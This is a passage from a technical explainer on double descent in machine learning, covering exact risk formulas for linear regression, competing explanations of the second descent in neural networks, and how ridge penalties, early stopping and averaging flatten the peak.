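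*Double Descent Demystified* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) derives a general formula for this effect. Let X be the matrix of training inputs, with one row per example. The singular value decomposition splits X into perpendicular directions v_r. For each direction, the singular value σ_r measures how much the training inputs vary along it, and u_r describes how that variation is distributed over the examples.

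Now write the training answers as y = Xβ + e. Here β holds the weights of the best possible linear model, and e holds the residual errors, the part of each answer that even this model gets wrong. When p is at most n, the fitted weights are β + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀe. Rewriting X in terms of its singular values shows how far the prediction for a new input x is from that of the best linear model:

prediction error = the sum over r of (1/σ_r) × (x · v_r) × (u_r · e)

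The factor x · v_r measures how far the new input extends in direction v_r. The factor u_r · e measures how closely the residual errors line up with the training variation in that direction. In the example, the singular value is 1.41 along the first feature and 0.141 along the second. The errors line up entirely with the second direction, so it contributes the entire prediction error, (1/0.141) × 1 × 0.141 = 1.

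### Three things that must coincide

Because the formula multiplies three factors, a large error needs a small singular value, a new input that varies in the same direction, and some residual error to magnify. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on three real datasets (on house prices in California, diabetes and life expectancy) and a synthetic one. They varied the number of examples and kept the features fixed, which also takes a model through the threshold. Test error spiked at p = n on all four. They then removed each of the three factors separately:

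| Factor | How Schaeffer and colleagues removed it | The same change in the two-feature example |
|---|---|---|
| Small singular values | Set every singular value below a cutoff to zero | The second weight becomes 0, which is correct |
| Test inputs that vary in weak directions | Projected the test inputs onto the strong directions | The new input becomes (1, 0), and the prediction is correct |
| Residual errors | Replaced the answers with those of a linear model fitted to the whole dataset | The training answers become 1 and 1, and both weights are correct |

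Each change shrank or removed the peak. *Double descent in quantum kernel methods* (2025) reports the same pattern in models whose features come from a quantum circuit.

The formula also explains why the error at the training inputs is bounded, as it was for the polynomials in the first section. For the i-th training input, x · v_r equals σ_r times the i-th entry of u_r, so the small singular value cancels.

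Residual errors can be systematic, as when a straight line is fitted to a curve or a model lacks a relevant feature. Their direction matters as much as their size. In *Double Descent Demystified* (ICLR Blogposts), a later version of the same work, Schaeffer and colleagues altered the residual errors along the weakest directions. Test error rose by a factor of 10 to 1,000, while training error did not change.

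### Why small singular values appear near p = n

The first training example adds variation in one direction. The second usually overlaps with the first, so it adds less variation in a new direction. When n reaches p, only one new direction remains for the last example to add, and that example is unlikely to extend far along it. Further examples add variation in the weak directions.

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, make this exact for features that are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Their calculation has a simple geometric reading. When p is at least n, take one training example and subtract everything it shares with the other n − 1. What is left lies in p − n + 1 dimensions. If it is short, the model needs large weights to fit the residual error of that example. The average of one over its squared length is 1/(p − n −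 1), and adding this up over all the examples gives a magnification factor of

n/(p − n − 1)

With 40 examples and 60 features, the factor is 40/19, or about 2. With 42 features, it is 40. When p is below n, the same argument with the roles of features and examples swapped gives a factor of p/(n − p − 1).

The average error is infinite when the remainder after the subtraction has only one or two dimensions, which happens for p = n − 1, n and n + 1. Any particular training set still gives a finite error, but in occasional training sets the remainder is almost zero, and these make the average infinite.

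### Minimum-norm solutions

Beyond p = n, the minimum-norm solution is the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, the same choice that produced the second descent for polynomials. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) explains that this choice is natural because gradient descent on the squared error reaches it if the weights start at zero and the steps are small enough. Each update adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the weights, so the weights remain one. The minimum-norm solution is the only exact fit of that form.

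Adding a third feature to the earlier example shows why extra features help. The feature is 1 in the first training example and −1 in the second, and it has no bearing on the true answer. The minimum-norm weights are now about 1, 0.01 and 0.10, so the prediction for the new input (1, 1, 1) is 1.11, compared with 2 before. The useless feature varies strongly in training, so a small weight on it is enough to absorb the measurement errors. Adding random features can improve a classifier at the peak in the same way, as Skurichina and Duin found in 1998. More generally, Hastie and colleagues explain that with more features, the model can spread the same fit over more weights and make their total size smaller.

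The model still stores the noise. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) finds that, in a sequence of growing models, all those that fit the training labels exactly store the same amount of information about them. The effect of the noise in those labels on predictions at other inputs rises and falls with the test error.

Extra features also have a drawback. The n training inputs span only n of the p directions, and the minimum-norm solution has no component in the rest. With Gaussian features, it loses on average a fraction 1 − n/p of the squared signal in the p features. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) describes growth beyond the threshold as giving a model of fixed capacity better features, because the number of directions it can fit stays at n.

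### The exact risk

These pieces add up to the full test error. Suppose that the true answer depends on D features, of which the model uses p. Let S be the sum of squared true weights on the features it uses, R the same sum for the features it omits, and s² the variance of the noise. Belkin, Hsu and Xu prove that the risk, meaning the expected squared error on a new example, is

(R + s²) × (1 + p/(n − p − 1)) if p < n − 1

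S × (1 − n/p) + (R + s²) × (1 + n/(p − n − 1)) if p > n + 1

and infinite in between. The term S(1 − n/p) is the signal lost in directions that the training inputs don't cover. R and s² always appear together because the features are independent, so the model has no way to distinguish the effect of an omitted feature from noise.

The formula also shows how more data can increase the risk. In one example, a model uses 60 of 100 features, the total squared signal of 1 is spread evenly over all 100, and the noise variance is 0.04. The risk is 1.57 with 40 training examples, rises to 26 with 58, which is close to the threshold, and falls to 1.12 with 100.

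### The same formula with two different best sizes

Belkin, Hsu and Xu use these values of signal and noise, with 40 training examples, to compare two ways of building up a model. In one, each added feature brings an equal share of the signal. In the other, the squared weight of feature j is proportional to 1/j², and the model adds the strongest features first. Recomputing the risk from the formula gives:

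| Features used | Signal spread evenly | Strongest features first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 1.14 | 0.17 |
| 14 | 1.40 | 0.12 |
| 30 | 3.21 | 0.23 |
| 38 | 25.7 | 1.94 |
| 39 to 41 | infinite | infinite |
| 42 | 25.4 | 2.03 |
| 53 | 2.34 | 0.44 |
| 70 | 1.11 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

When the signal is evenly spread, the best model uses all 100 features. There is no first descent, because each feature adds only 1% of the signal and further magnifies the effect of the signal still missing. Any model with 1 to 72 features does worse than one that ignores the data and always predicts zero.

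When the strongest features are added first, the best model uses 14 features. The first five capture 90% of the signal, so later ones add little except variance. The risk falls again after the peak, to about 0.44 at 53 features, but that is still nearly four times the minimum. Here a model of about the smallest sufficient size beats every larger one, whereas in the other case a small model does worse than the largest.

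The two models with 100 features have the same risk, 0.67, because both have access to the whole signal. Lost signal accounts for 0.60 of the risk, noise in the new answer for 0.04, and magnified noise for only 0.03. This risk is the lowest available in one case and more than five times the lowest in the other.

The difference comes from the order in which the model gains features. Adding the 1/j² features in random order would make the average risk at each size match the middle column of the table exactly. Belkin, Hsu and Xu call the other order "prescient", because it requires knowing in advance which features matter. They associate it with scientific work in which experts choose the variables, and the random order with machine learning, where features are often plentiful but individually weak.

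"Largest is best" also has limits within this model. If the noise variance were above 0.59 instead of 0.04, the best choice for an evenly spread signal would be to use no features. Any features added after the hundredth would carry no signal, and the risk would rise again, to 0.85 at 200 features.

Hastie and colleagues examine cases between these extremes, for very large n and p. In one such case, the share of the signal still missing falls as (1 + p/n) to the power −a. If the total signal exceeds the noise variance, the best model size lies beyond the threshold whenever a is at most 1 + s²/(total signal), which is 1.04 with the values above. Large models are therefore favoured when the missing signal shrinks slowly as features are added.

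They also describe a case in which risk keeps falling however many features one adds past the threshold. In this case, the target depends on a few hidden quantities, and each feature is a noisy measurement of them. Every additional feature therefore helps the model average out the noise.

### What carries over to trained networks

The closest match is a network whose first layer has fixed random weights, so training only fits a linear model to the outputs of the hidden units. *The generalization error of random features regression* (2019) derives the test error for very large networks of this kind and finds the peak where the number of hidden units equals the number of examples. It also finds that the best amount of regularisation removes the peak.

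The peak also arises with non-Gaussian features. Belkin, Hsu and Xu again find infinite risk near p = n in a second model, built from Fourier series, this time without noise. *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026) extends the analysis to noisy data.

Omitted signal helps to explain why networks can show a peak on clean labels. In the example with evenly spread signal, removing all the noise lowers the risk at 38 features only from 25.7 to 24.2. *The Geometry of Over-parameterized Regression and Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) finds the same kind of peak for random hidden units when the labels are an exact linear function of the inputs. The peak arises because the units cannot accurately represent some directions in the data. Both results support the suggestion by Nakkiran and colleagues that label noise stands in for a broader mismatch between the data and what a model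 can readily express.

Networks that train all their layers are harder to analyse. If a network is so wide that its weights barely move during training, its output is approximately linear in the changes to the weights, and each weight acts like one feature. Hastie and colleagues stress that this correspondence with linear regression holds only in the "lazy" regime, where the weights barely move. Most networks also learn their features, which could considerably change how they behave once they fit the training data exactly.

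*Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (Singh, Lucchi and colleagues, 2022) does not assume that the weights barely change during training. It estimates how the loss on a new example would change if that example joined the training set, and derives a lower bound on test loss. The bound grows as the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the Hessian shrinks. The Hessian is the matrix describing how the training loss curves around the trained weights, and in linear regression its eigenvalues are proportional to the squared singular values of X. Singh and colleagues use random matrix theory to show that the bound becomes infinite at the interpolation threshold.

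This is good evidence that trained networks also magnify errors, though the theorem covers networks with a single output and relies on a first-order approximation. It is weaker evidence for the second descent, since a falling lower bound does not guarantee that the loss falls.

Learning features can change the position and height of the peak. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares a learner with fixed features to one that adapts them, in a model simple enough to solve. The adaptive learner reached its peak with much less data, and the peak was substantially lower but still present.

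Even the number of peaks depends on the structure of the features. *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* (2026) attributes the single peak in the standard theory to its assumption of uniform data matrices, and finds additional peaks when the matrices are more structured.

The best sizes in the table don't transfer to networks, because widening a network doesn't add features from a fixed list. Training shapes the new hidden units along with the old ones, so a network may learn the strong features without anyone ranking them in advance, or may spread its units over many weak ones. Experiments are therefore needed to find where its best size lies relative to the threshold.

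## Competing explanations of the second descent

In linear regression, an exact formula explains both the peak in test error and the fall after it. No such formula exists for networks that train all their layers, and researchers have proposed at least seven explanations for why the test error of these networks falls again. Several of these explanations describe the same quantity in different terms, so it helps to identify what each one alone predicts.

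### Two ways of adding parameters

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar argue in *A U-turn on Double Descent* that the second descent begins where the experimenter switches, often without noticing, from one way of adding parameters to another. They repeated the experiments in which Belkin and colleagues had found double descent outside neural networks, using decision trees, boosting and regression.

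A decision tree sorts examples into leaves and predicts the average label in each leaf. It can't have more leaves than training examples, so once a tree reached its maximum, Belkin and colleagues could add parameters only by growing more trees and averaging them. Curth and colleagues varied the two numbers separately. Test error followed a U-shape or levelled off as they added leaves to a fixed number of trees, and only fell as they added trees with a fixed number of leaves. The double descent curve was the first of these curves followed by the second. Curth and colleagues could move the peak or remove it by switching to extra trees earlier, at 50, 100 or 200 leaves. Boosting, which trains trees one after another to correct the remaining errors, gave the same result.

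Regression on random features has two parameter counts, the number of directions fitted and the number of features used to construct them. Curth and colleagues prove that, past the interpolation threshold, the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to finding the n directions in which the features vary across the n training inputs, then running ordinary least squares on those directions. Further features therefore only improve the directions. To separate the two effects, they used 10,000 training examples, fitted only the 2,500, 5,000 or 7,500 strongest directions, and then added features. The peak moved to the point where they switched from adding directions to adding features. Switching back and forth produced several peaks, some of them beyond the interpolation threshold, and a second descent could occur in models that never fitted the training data exactly. No account that ties the peak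 to exact fitting predicts these results.

To put both kinds of growth on one axis, they count effective parameters, the degrees of freedom that a fitted model uses in its predictions. Every model in these experiments predicts a weighted sum of the training labels, s₁(x)y₁ + … + sₙ(x)yₙ, with weights that depend on the input x. For any m inputs,

effective parameters = (n/m) × the sum over those inputs of [s₁(x)² + … + sₙ(x)²]

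A method that averages the labels of the k nearest training examples gives each a weight of 1/k, so it has n/k effective parameters. Ordinary regression on p features has p effective parameters at the training inputs. Once a regression model fits the data exactly, its prediction at each training input gives that input's own label a weight of 1, so the number of effective parameters at those inputs stays at n. At new inputs, this number falls as the model grows. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against the number at new inputs, the double descent curves became U-shaped.

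The effective parameter count explains less than it seems to, because it is nearly the same quantity as the variance. If the labels carry noise of variance σ² and the weights don't depend on the labels, noise adds σ² × [s₁(x)² + … + sₙ(x)²] to the variance of the prediction at x. The count does not include bias, so it accounts for the peak but does not determine which side of it has lower risk. In the earlier regression example with 40 training examples, a model with 42 features has on average 1,600 effective parameters at new inputs, while models with 16 and 100 features have about 28 and 27. Despite their similar counts, the 16- and 100-feature models have risks of 0.12 and 0.67 when the strongest features come first, and 1.49 and 0.67 when the signal is evenly spread.

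Curth and colleagues deliberately left out neural networks, where widening involves no obvious switch between ways of adding parameters. A year later, the same three researchers took up networks in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar, 2024). They approximate each training update by a linear one and add up the changes. With squared error, every prediction then becomes a weighted sum of the training labels plus a term from the starting weights, so they can count effective parameters as before. On a small MNIST task, the approximation stayed very close to the real network as long as the learning rate was low. They then widened one-hidden-layer networks that tell cats from dogs, and found that double descent goes together with a divergence between the effective parameters at training inputs and at test inputs. Grokking goes together with the same kind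 of divergence. This work extends the measurement to networks, but nobody has yet identified two axes of network size that can be varied independently, as the numbers of leaves and trees can.

### Selection among many fitting solutions

Belkin and colleagues offered a different explanation. A larger network can represent more functions that fit the training data, so the simplest of them is at least as simple as before, and training tends to find simple ones. *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"*, a blog post, applies this to the peak. If there is effectively only one way to fit the data at the threshold, as Nakkiran and colleagues suggest, gradient descent's preference for simple functions can't affect the outcome there, though it can past the threshold.

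Sceptics have objected that regularisation acts at every network size. A weight decay penalty is part of the loss from the first update, so if a preference for simple functions helps generalisation past the threshold, it should also help at the threshold. Defenders reply that training prioritises fitting the data so strongly that the preference only breaks ties between equally good fits. The sceptics want to see how the training dynamics would produce this effect.

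In linear regression without a penalty, gradient descent's preference for small weights only selects among exact fits, and at the threshold there is only one. With a penalty, the sceptics are right that regularisation helps at the threshold. Li and Goldenfeld (2026), in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem*, calculate that a weak penalty of strength λ makes the infinite peak finite, with a height proportional to 1/√λ, so quadrupling the penalty halves the peak. Selecting among exact fits is the limiting case as the penalty approaches zero. The main image experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues used no weight decay, so the sceptics' objection does not apply to them directly, but it does apply to explanations of the second descent that rely on an explicit penalty.

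If selection is the right account, the choice of training procedure should matter most where many solutions fit the training data. Two networks of the same width, both with zero training error, could then generalise very differently. *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions* (2026) reports such a case. Very wide one-hidden-layer networks reached zero training error but had very large test errors, a "double ascent". Size alone had therefore not produced a second descent, but retraining a network with 5,000 hidden units for 4,000 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01 brought the test error back down.

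The weak point of this explanation is the word "simple". For linear models it means a small sum of squared weights, and the polynomials from the first section show that minimising this sum can still give a poor fit if the building blocks don't suit the target. For deep networks, nobody has established exactly what the preference is, and without an independent measure of simplicity, one can always call the solution that generalised well the simple one. The blog post suggests that a large network contains small subnetworks which happen to start close to a good solution, and that training can concentrate on these unless it needs the whole network to fit the data. It labels this idea speculation.

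### Where the variance comes from

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes double descent largely to the variance term in the classical decomposition, which rises sharply near the threshold and can shrink again beyond it. This leaves open which source of randomness causes the variance. Two networks of the same size can disagree because they saw different training inputs, because different labels were wrong, or because they started from different random weights. An experimenter can separate these sources by changing one and holding the others fixed. For example, averaging the outputs of many networks trained on the same data removes only the variance due to starting weights and, if it also varies, the random order of the training batches.

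In *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019) trained networks with five hidden layers to tell odd digits from even ones, using 10,000 MNIST images, each compressed to ten numbers. The test error of single networks peaked at the threshold and then fell slowly. When they averaged the outputs of 20 networks with different starting weights, the error was almost flat beyond the threshold. On this task, nearly all of the second descent came from a decline in the variation caused by the random starting weights.

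Their theory explains why test error falls so slowly as the network grows. An infinitely wide network behaves like a fixed, non-random kernel method, and a network with N parameters deviates from it by a random amount proportional to N^(−1/4). The extra test error grows with the square of this deviation, so it shrinks as N^(−1/2), and doubling the number of parameters removes about 29% of it. With a correction term, their fitted curve falls from an error of about 6.6% at 100,000 parameters to 5.9% at a million, and its limit is 5.4%. The theory assumes that weights barely move during training, but *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) measured the same decline in networks that do learn features. *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning* (2020) concludes that this randomness produces the second descent for generic datasets and deep architectures.

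That conclusion is too broad, because linear regression from a fixed starting point has no randomness of this kind but still has a peak and a second descent, both due to the sampling of the inputs and the noise in the answers. In convolutional networks, both kinds of source seem to contribute. Cheng and Spiegel compared widths 8 and 10, where test error is rising towards the peak, with 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels randomised. When they averaged 32 or more networks, test error fell from width 8 to width 10 instead of rising. With every label random, test loss still rose from width 10 to width 14 after averaging 16 networks. Sixteen may be too few, but the result suggests that noise shared by all the networks, because they trained on the same labels, also contributes.

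Splitting the variance among its sources doesn't always give a unique answer. The spread due to starting weights can depend on which labels are wrong, so the share assigned to each source depends on the order in which one averages them out. The split also doesn't explain why any source becomes so large at the threshold.

### Bayesian accounts

A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability for every setting of the parameters before seeing the data, and updates it to a posterior afterwards. To compare models of different sizes, one asks how probable each makes the observed data, averaged over its prior. This automatically favours small models. For a model with k parameters and n observations, the Bayesian Information Criterion gives the approximation

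log evidence ≈ log-likelihood of the best fit − (k/2) log n

With 20 observations, an extra parameter raises a model's Bayesian evidence only if it makes the data at least about 4.5 times as probable, which looks hard to reconcile with a second descent. Polson and Sokolov answer that evidence and test error are separate matters. A model with 50 coefficients may have low evidence and still predict well if its prior keeps most of the coefficients close to zero. In their view, double descent may be "partly a mirage", a by-product of the priors that people build into large models. The minimum-norm fit, for example, is what the Bayesian average becomes when the prior on the weights is a bell curve centred on zero and the assumed noise shrinks to nothing.

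The approximation holds only when observations greatly outnumber parameters, so it is of little use for models past the threshold. Since a different prior gives a different curve, the account also makes no definite prediction until someone specifies the prior.

Ordinary training returns a single best fit, while a true Bayesian predictor averages over all plausible parameter settings. Cheng and Spiegel prove that the excess test loss of the single best fit is at most the sum of four terms, which account for: (1) mismatch between the data and the network family, (2) the unavoidable loss from not knowing the parameters in advance, (3) the choice of prior, and (4) the use of a single fit instead of the Bayesian average. The second term can never fall as the family grows, so it can't cause a second descent. They suspect that the fourth term causes it.

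Gradient descent with added random noise approximated the average, because in the long run it visits parameter settings in proportion to their posterior probability. The prediction at each width combined eight such runs. With 20% noisy labels, the combined prediction had no pronounced peak. With purely random labels, the mismatch term is zero because a network can represent "all classes equally likely" exactly. At width 14, where single networks were badly overconfident, the Bayesian approximation had the same loss as guessing.

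A well-averaged predictor should show no peak at any size if the prior is reasonable. But comparing a noisy sampler with ordinary training changes three things at once: the prior acts as a weight penalty, the added noise discourages precise fitting, and the averaging removes variance. Any one of these could flatten the peak. The sampler also need not fit the training labels exactly, in which case it never reaches the threshold that ordinary training must cross. At the widths Cheng and Spiegel checked, longer runs and smaller steps changed the loss by at most 0.019. This suggests that the sampling was reliable, but it does not separate the three causes.

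### Jamming and broken ergodicity

When particles are packed densely enough, they can no longer avoid touching and the pile turns rigid, which physicists call jamming. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019), in *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, map this onto the training of two-class networks. The particles' positions correspond to the network's parameters, their density to the number of training examples per parameter, and each overlap between particles to an example that the network has not yet classified by a sufficient margin. A network with enough parameters can classify every example by that margin. As the data grow or the network shrinks, it eventually jams, and some examples remain short of the margin however long it trains.

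Two predictions about the threshold follow from the analogy and from no other account. The number of unsatisfied examples should jump at the threshold rather than rise gradually from zero, and with a common activation function, the threshold should lie at no more than four parameters per training example. Both predictions held for random data. Networks with about 8,000 parameters fitted every example up to about 2.8 examples per parameter. Just above that level, the number of unsatisfied examples jumped to about three quarters of the number of parameters. (Each random two-class label carries one bit, so these networks stored about 2.8 bits per parameter, which is within the range of storage estimates for language models.) The threshold did not depend on depth, and it came at a much smaller network size for real digits than for random data.

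Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2018), in *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, connected the transition to test error. On MNIST, as network size increased, test error fell, rose to a sharp cusp at the transition and then slowly declined. The cusps for three different amounts of training data lined up when the researchers measured network size relative to the transition. Overfitting during training, meaning the gap between a network's final error and its best earlier error, was large only near the transition. Geiger and colleagues argue that the error peaks there because the size of the network's output diverges as 1/(N − N*), where N is the number of parameters and N* is that number at the transition.

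This theory explains well where networks stop fitting their data, but it explains generalisation much less well. The divergence rests on a simple argument rather than a proof, and the same group explains the decline beyond the transition by the randomness of the starting weights, which is the variance account again. The sharp jump also requires a loss that reaches exactly zero. With cross-entropy, the weights drift indefinitely and the transition blurs.

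Li and Goldenfeld draw on another idea from physics. A system is ergodic if it eventually forgets where it started. They analysed linear regression trained by stochastic gradient descent, with α features per training example, and found that training forgets its starting weights when α is below 1 but never fully does so above 1. The final test error is

D / (1 − α) if α < 1

(1 − 1/α) × C + D × α / (α − 1) if α > 1

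Here D is the noise variance, and C is the average squared true weight plus the variance of the starting weights. The fraction 1 − 1/α is the share of the starting error that training never corrects, because it lies in directions the data do not constrain. Li and Goldenfeld compare this lasting memory of the starting weights to the current in a superconductor, which keeps flowing with nothing driving it, and say it limits how much noise the model absorbs.

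The formula shows that memory also adds error, since the first term grows with model size and only the second falls. If the model starts from zero and the true weights and the noise both have variance 1, the error drops from 11.1 at α = 1.1 to 2.5 at α = 2 and approaches 2 for very large models. If the starting weights vary as much as the true ones, the error reaches its minimum of about 2.8 at α = 3.4 and then climbs towards 3. The formula therefore predicts that the scale of the starting weights has no effect on the final error below the threshold and a growing effect above it. For a zero start, the result reduces to the familiar regression formula, so the new results are the dynamics and the dependence on the starting weights. At the threshold, for example, the error keeps growing with the square root of the training time. Li and Goldenfeld expect similar behaviour in other architectures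 but have not demonstrated it.

### An effective dimension that falls as networks grow

Perhaps larger networks end up with simpler internal representations. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, define a "Riemannian dimension" for an individual trained network. For each layer, they count how many directions the layer's features occupy to any meaningful degree across the training data, multiply this by the layer's width, and add up the results. Leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors, they prove that

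test loss − training loss ≤ √(Riemannian dimension / n)

The bound applies to networks that learn features, unlike theories that assume nearly fixed weights. They measured the dimension in fully connected networks on MNIST and in residual networks on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Parameters | Riemannian dimension | Test error minus training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, width 64 | 6.0 million | 64.3 million | 2.05% |
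| MNIST, width 512 | 8.4 million | 53.2 million | 1.86% |
| MNIST, width 1,024 | 14.2 million | 52.7 million | 2.15% |
| MNIST, width 4,096 | 115 million | 48.0 million | 2.10% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 0.27 million | 8.8 million | 7.52% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 0.46 million | 10.0 million | 6.95% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 0.85 million | 5.2 million | 6.37% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 1.72 million | 2.6 million | 5.76% |

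Taken literally, the bound is far too loose to explain the gaps between test and training error. For a dimension of 48 million and 60,000 training images it gives √800, or about 28, while an error gap can't exceed 1. The measure is therefore useful only for ranking networks. It doesn't do this on MNIST, where the dimension falls steadily with width but the gap shows no trend. On CIFAR-10 both fall overall, although ResNet-32 has a higher dimension than ResNet-20 and a smaller gap.

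A bigger problem is that nearly all these networks fit their training data almost perfectly. The smallest residual network had a training error of 0.16%, and all the others were at or below 0.03%, so the measurements don't show what happens at the peak. If effective dimension explains double descent, it must rise as networks approach the threshold and fall beyond it. Measuring it across a range of small networks trained on noisy labels could test this.

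Different measures of a model's effective number of parameters disagree. Spigler and colleagues counted the independent directions in which changing the weights changes a network's output, and found almost as many as there were parameters. Curth and colleagues note that an older Bayesian count, based on the curvature of the training loss, does not fall past the threshold in linear regression. Only measures based on what the trained model does with its inputs have shown a decline.

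### Features learned at different speeds

A single network can also go through a second descent as it trains. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) describes an earlier proposal, based on experiments with convolutional networks, that the error curve in this case is several superimposed bias-variance trade-offs. Under this proposal, different parts of the network learn at different speeds, and each has its own U-shaped error curve over time.

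Two independent features are enough to reproduce the effect. Each has a true weight of 1. Its learned weight starts at zero and approaches a noisy estimate of the true one, and after it has covered a fraction a of the distance, its expected squared error is

(1 − a)² + v a²

where v is the variance of the noise in the estimate. Let one feature be fast and noisy (v = 1) and the other a hundred times slower and much cleaner (v = 0.1). The total error starts at 2 and falls to 1.49 while the fast feature picks up its signal. It then climbs to 1.89 as that feature absorbs noise, and finally drops to about 1.10 as the slow one catches up. If both learned at the same speed, the total would have a single minimum.

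This calculation involves no interpolation threshold, so the account predicts that a peak over training time can occur in a network that never fits its data. It also predicts that matching the speeds, for example through separate learning rates for different layers, should remove the peak. The account can explain why Nakkiran and colleagues saw this peak only with wrong labels, since the fast feature does no damage without noise. But their peak came just as the training error approached zero, which would have to be a coincidence unless the features that absorb noise also complete the fit. The account also does not explain the second descent over network size unless size acts like training time, as Davies and colleagues suggested in their work on competing patterns.

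### Which accounts can be true together

Most of these explanations are compatible. In linear regression, four of them describe the same quantity, the part of the variance due to noise. This quantity is proportional to the effective parameter count at new inputs. It falls because gradient descent selects small weights among many exact fits, and that selection is the limit of a Bayesian average. Jamming also accounts for the location of the threshold in networks, and broken ergodicity accounts for the influence of the starting weights. The explanation based on learning speeds concerns a different curve and could hold alongside any of the others.

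| Account | What falls after the peak | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Two ways of adding parameters | Effective parameters at new inputs | A second descent in networks while this count stays level |
| Selection | Complexity of the chosen fit | Past the threshold, no effect of the training procedure on test error |
| Variance from starting weights | Disagreement between networks trained on the same data | A second descent that survives averaging over many starts |
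| Bayesian | Loss from using one fit instead of the average | A peak in a well-sampled Bayesian average |
| Jamming | Size of the network's output | A peak that stays put when the threshold moves |
| Broken ergodicity | Noise absorbed by the weights | Past the threshold, no effect of the starting weights on test error |
| Effective dimension | Directions that the features occupy | No rise in the dimension on the way to the threshold |
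| Learning speeds | Error in the slowly learned features | A peak over time when all parts learn equally fast |

Researchers still disagree about whether exact fitting causes the peak or merely coincides with it, whether the variance comes mainly from the starting weights or from the data, and whether learned features matter. One experiment could address all three questions. Researchers would train a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, increasing its width through the threshold in fine steps. They would use every combination of, say, five sets of images, five draws of the wrong labels and five sets of starting weights at each width, and record the Riemannian dimension each time. Comparing these runs would show which source of variance rises and falls with the test error. Repeating the sweep with all but the last layer frozen at random values would show how much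 of the second descent depends on learned features.

Testing whether the second descent depends on exact fitting would take one more sweep, in which training stops at every width as soon as the training error reaches 5%. No network would then fit its training data exactly, and wide networks would stop sooner. If test error still rose and fell again with width, the link to the interpolation threshold would be incidental, as Curth and colleagues found for trees and regression. If the peak vanished, the result would favour explanations that depend on exact fitting. However, stopping early also limits how much noise any network fits, so the stopping level would have to be varied as well.

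## Regularisation, ensembles and language models short of data

Researchers still disagree about what causes the second descent, but they can reliably flatten the peak before it by penalising large weights, stopping training early or averaging several networks. These methods now also matter for language models, which increasingly have to train on the same text several times because computing power for training is growing much faster than the supply of text.

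### The ridge penalty

Ridge regression is the simplest case. It chooses the weights that minimise

sum of squared training errors + λ × sum of squared weights

where a larger λ means a stronger penalty. Along a direction with singular value σ_r, this multiplies the least-squares weight by σ_r² / (σ_r² + λ). The penalty therefore has little effect where the training inputs vary a lot, and a large effect where they hardly vary. In the earlier example with two features and two training examples, the squared singular values are 2 and 0.02. With λ = 0.1, the first weight falls from 1 to 0.95, and the second, which should be 0, falls from 1 to 0.17. The prediction for the new input (1, 1) drops from 2 to 1.12, when the true answer is 1.

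Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, derive the best λ for independent, normally distributed features. With p features, a total squared signal S and noise variance s², the expected squared error on a new example is

risk = s² + the average over training sets of the sum over r of [(S/p) λ² + s² σ_r²] / (σ_r² + λ)²

The sum covers all p directions, with σ_r = 0 for those in which the data have no component. The term with λ² is the error from shrinking the signal, and the other is the error from magnified noise. The risk is lowest at λ = p s² / S, however many examples there are. Each direction then adds s² / (σ_r² + λ) to the risk, which is at most S/p, so the tuned model never does worse on average than one that always predicts zero. More data cannot raise the tuned model's risk, because an extra example never lowers a singular value.

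They also prove that a larger model is never worse than a smaller one if each has its own best penalty and works with randomly chosen directions. The second condition matters. The table below returns to the regression with 40 training examples and 100 features, and adds the best penalty at each size. (The penalised figures use a standard approximation for large random matrices and, as before, count signal in the omitted features as noise.)

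| Features used | Even signal, no penalty | Even signal, best penalty | Strongest first, no penalty | Strongest first, best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 40 | infinite | 0.92 | infinite | 0.25 |
| 70 | 1.11 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The ridge penalty removes the peak in both cases. With an evenly spread signal, risk falls steadily as the model grows. When the strongest features enter first, risk rises steadily from 14 features onwards, so the small model still performs best. The penalty treats all features alike and can't replace knowing which ones matter.

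More data can hurt even when the penalty is tuned. Nakkiran and colleagues construct a task with one clean feature and one very noisy one, where going from one example to two raises the best achievable risk from under 8.157 to over 8.179. The noisy feature needs a strong penalty and the clean one a weak penalty, but the same λ applies to both.

For neural networks the evidence is experimental. The same researchers trained five-layer convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-100 for a million updates, with different amounts of weight decay. With little or no weight decay, test error peaked at an intermediate width, as it had in the 2019 experiments. The best amount of weight decay varied with width, and when each network used the best amount for its width, test error fell almost steadily as the networks got wider.

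### Stopping early and averaging

Early stopping works much like the ridge penalty. Gradient descent fits each direction at a speed proportional to σ_r², so it learns the strong directions long before the weak ones. In the two-feature example, when the first weight is 99% of the way to its final value, the second is only 4.5% of the way. Stopping there gives a prediction of about 1.04.

Averaging works differently. Suppose that K networks train on the same data from different random starts, and that their average is the final prediction. The expected squared error is then

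shared error + (single-network error − shared error) / K

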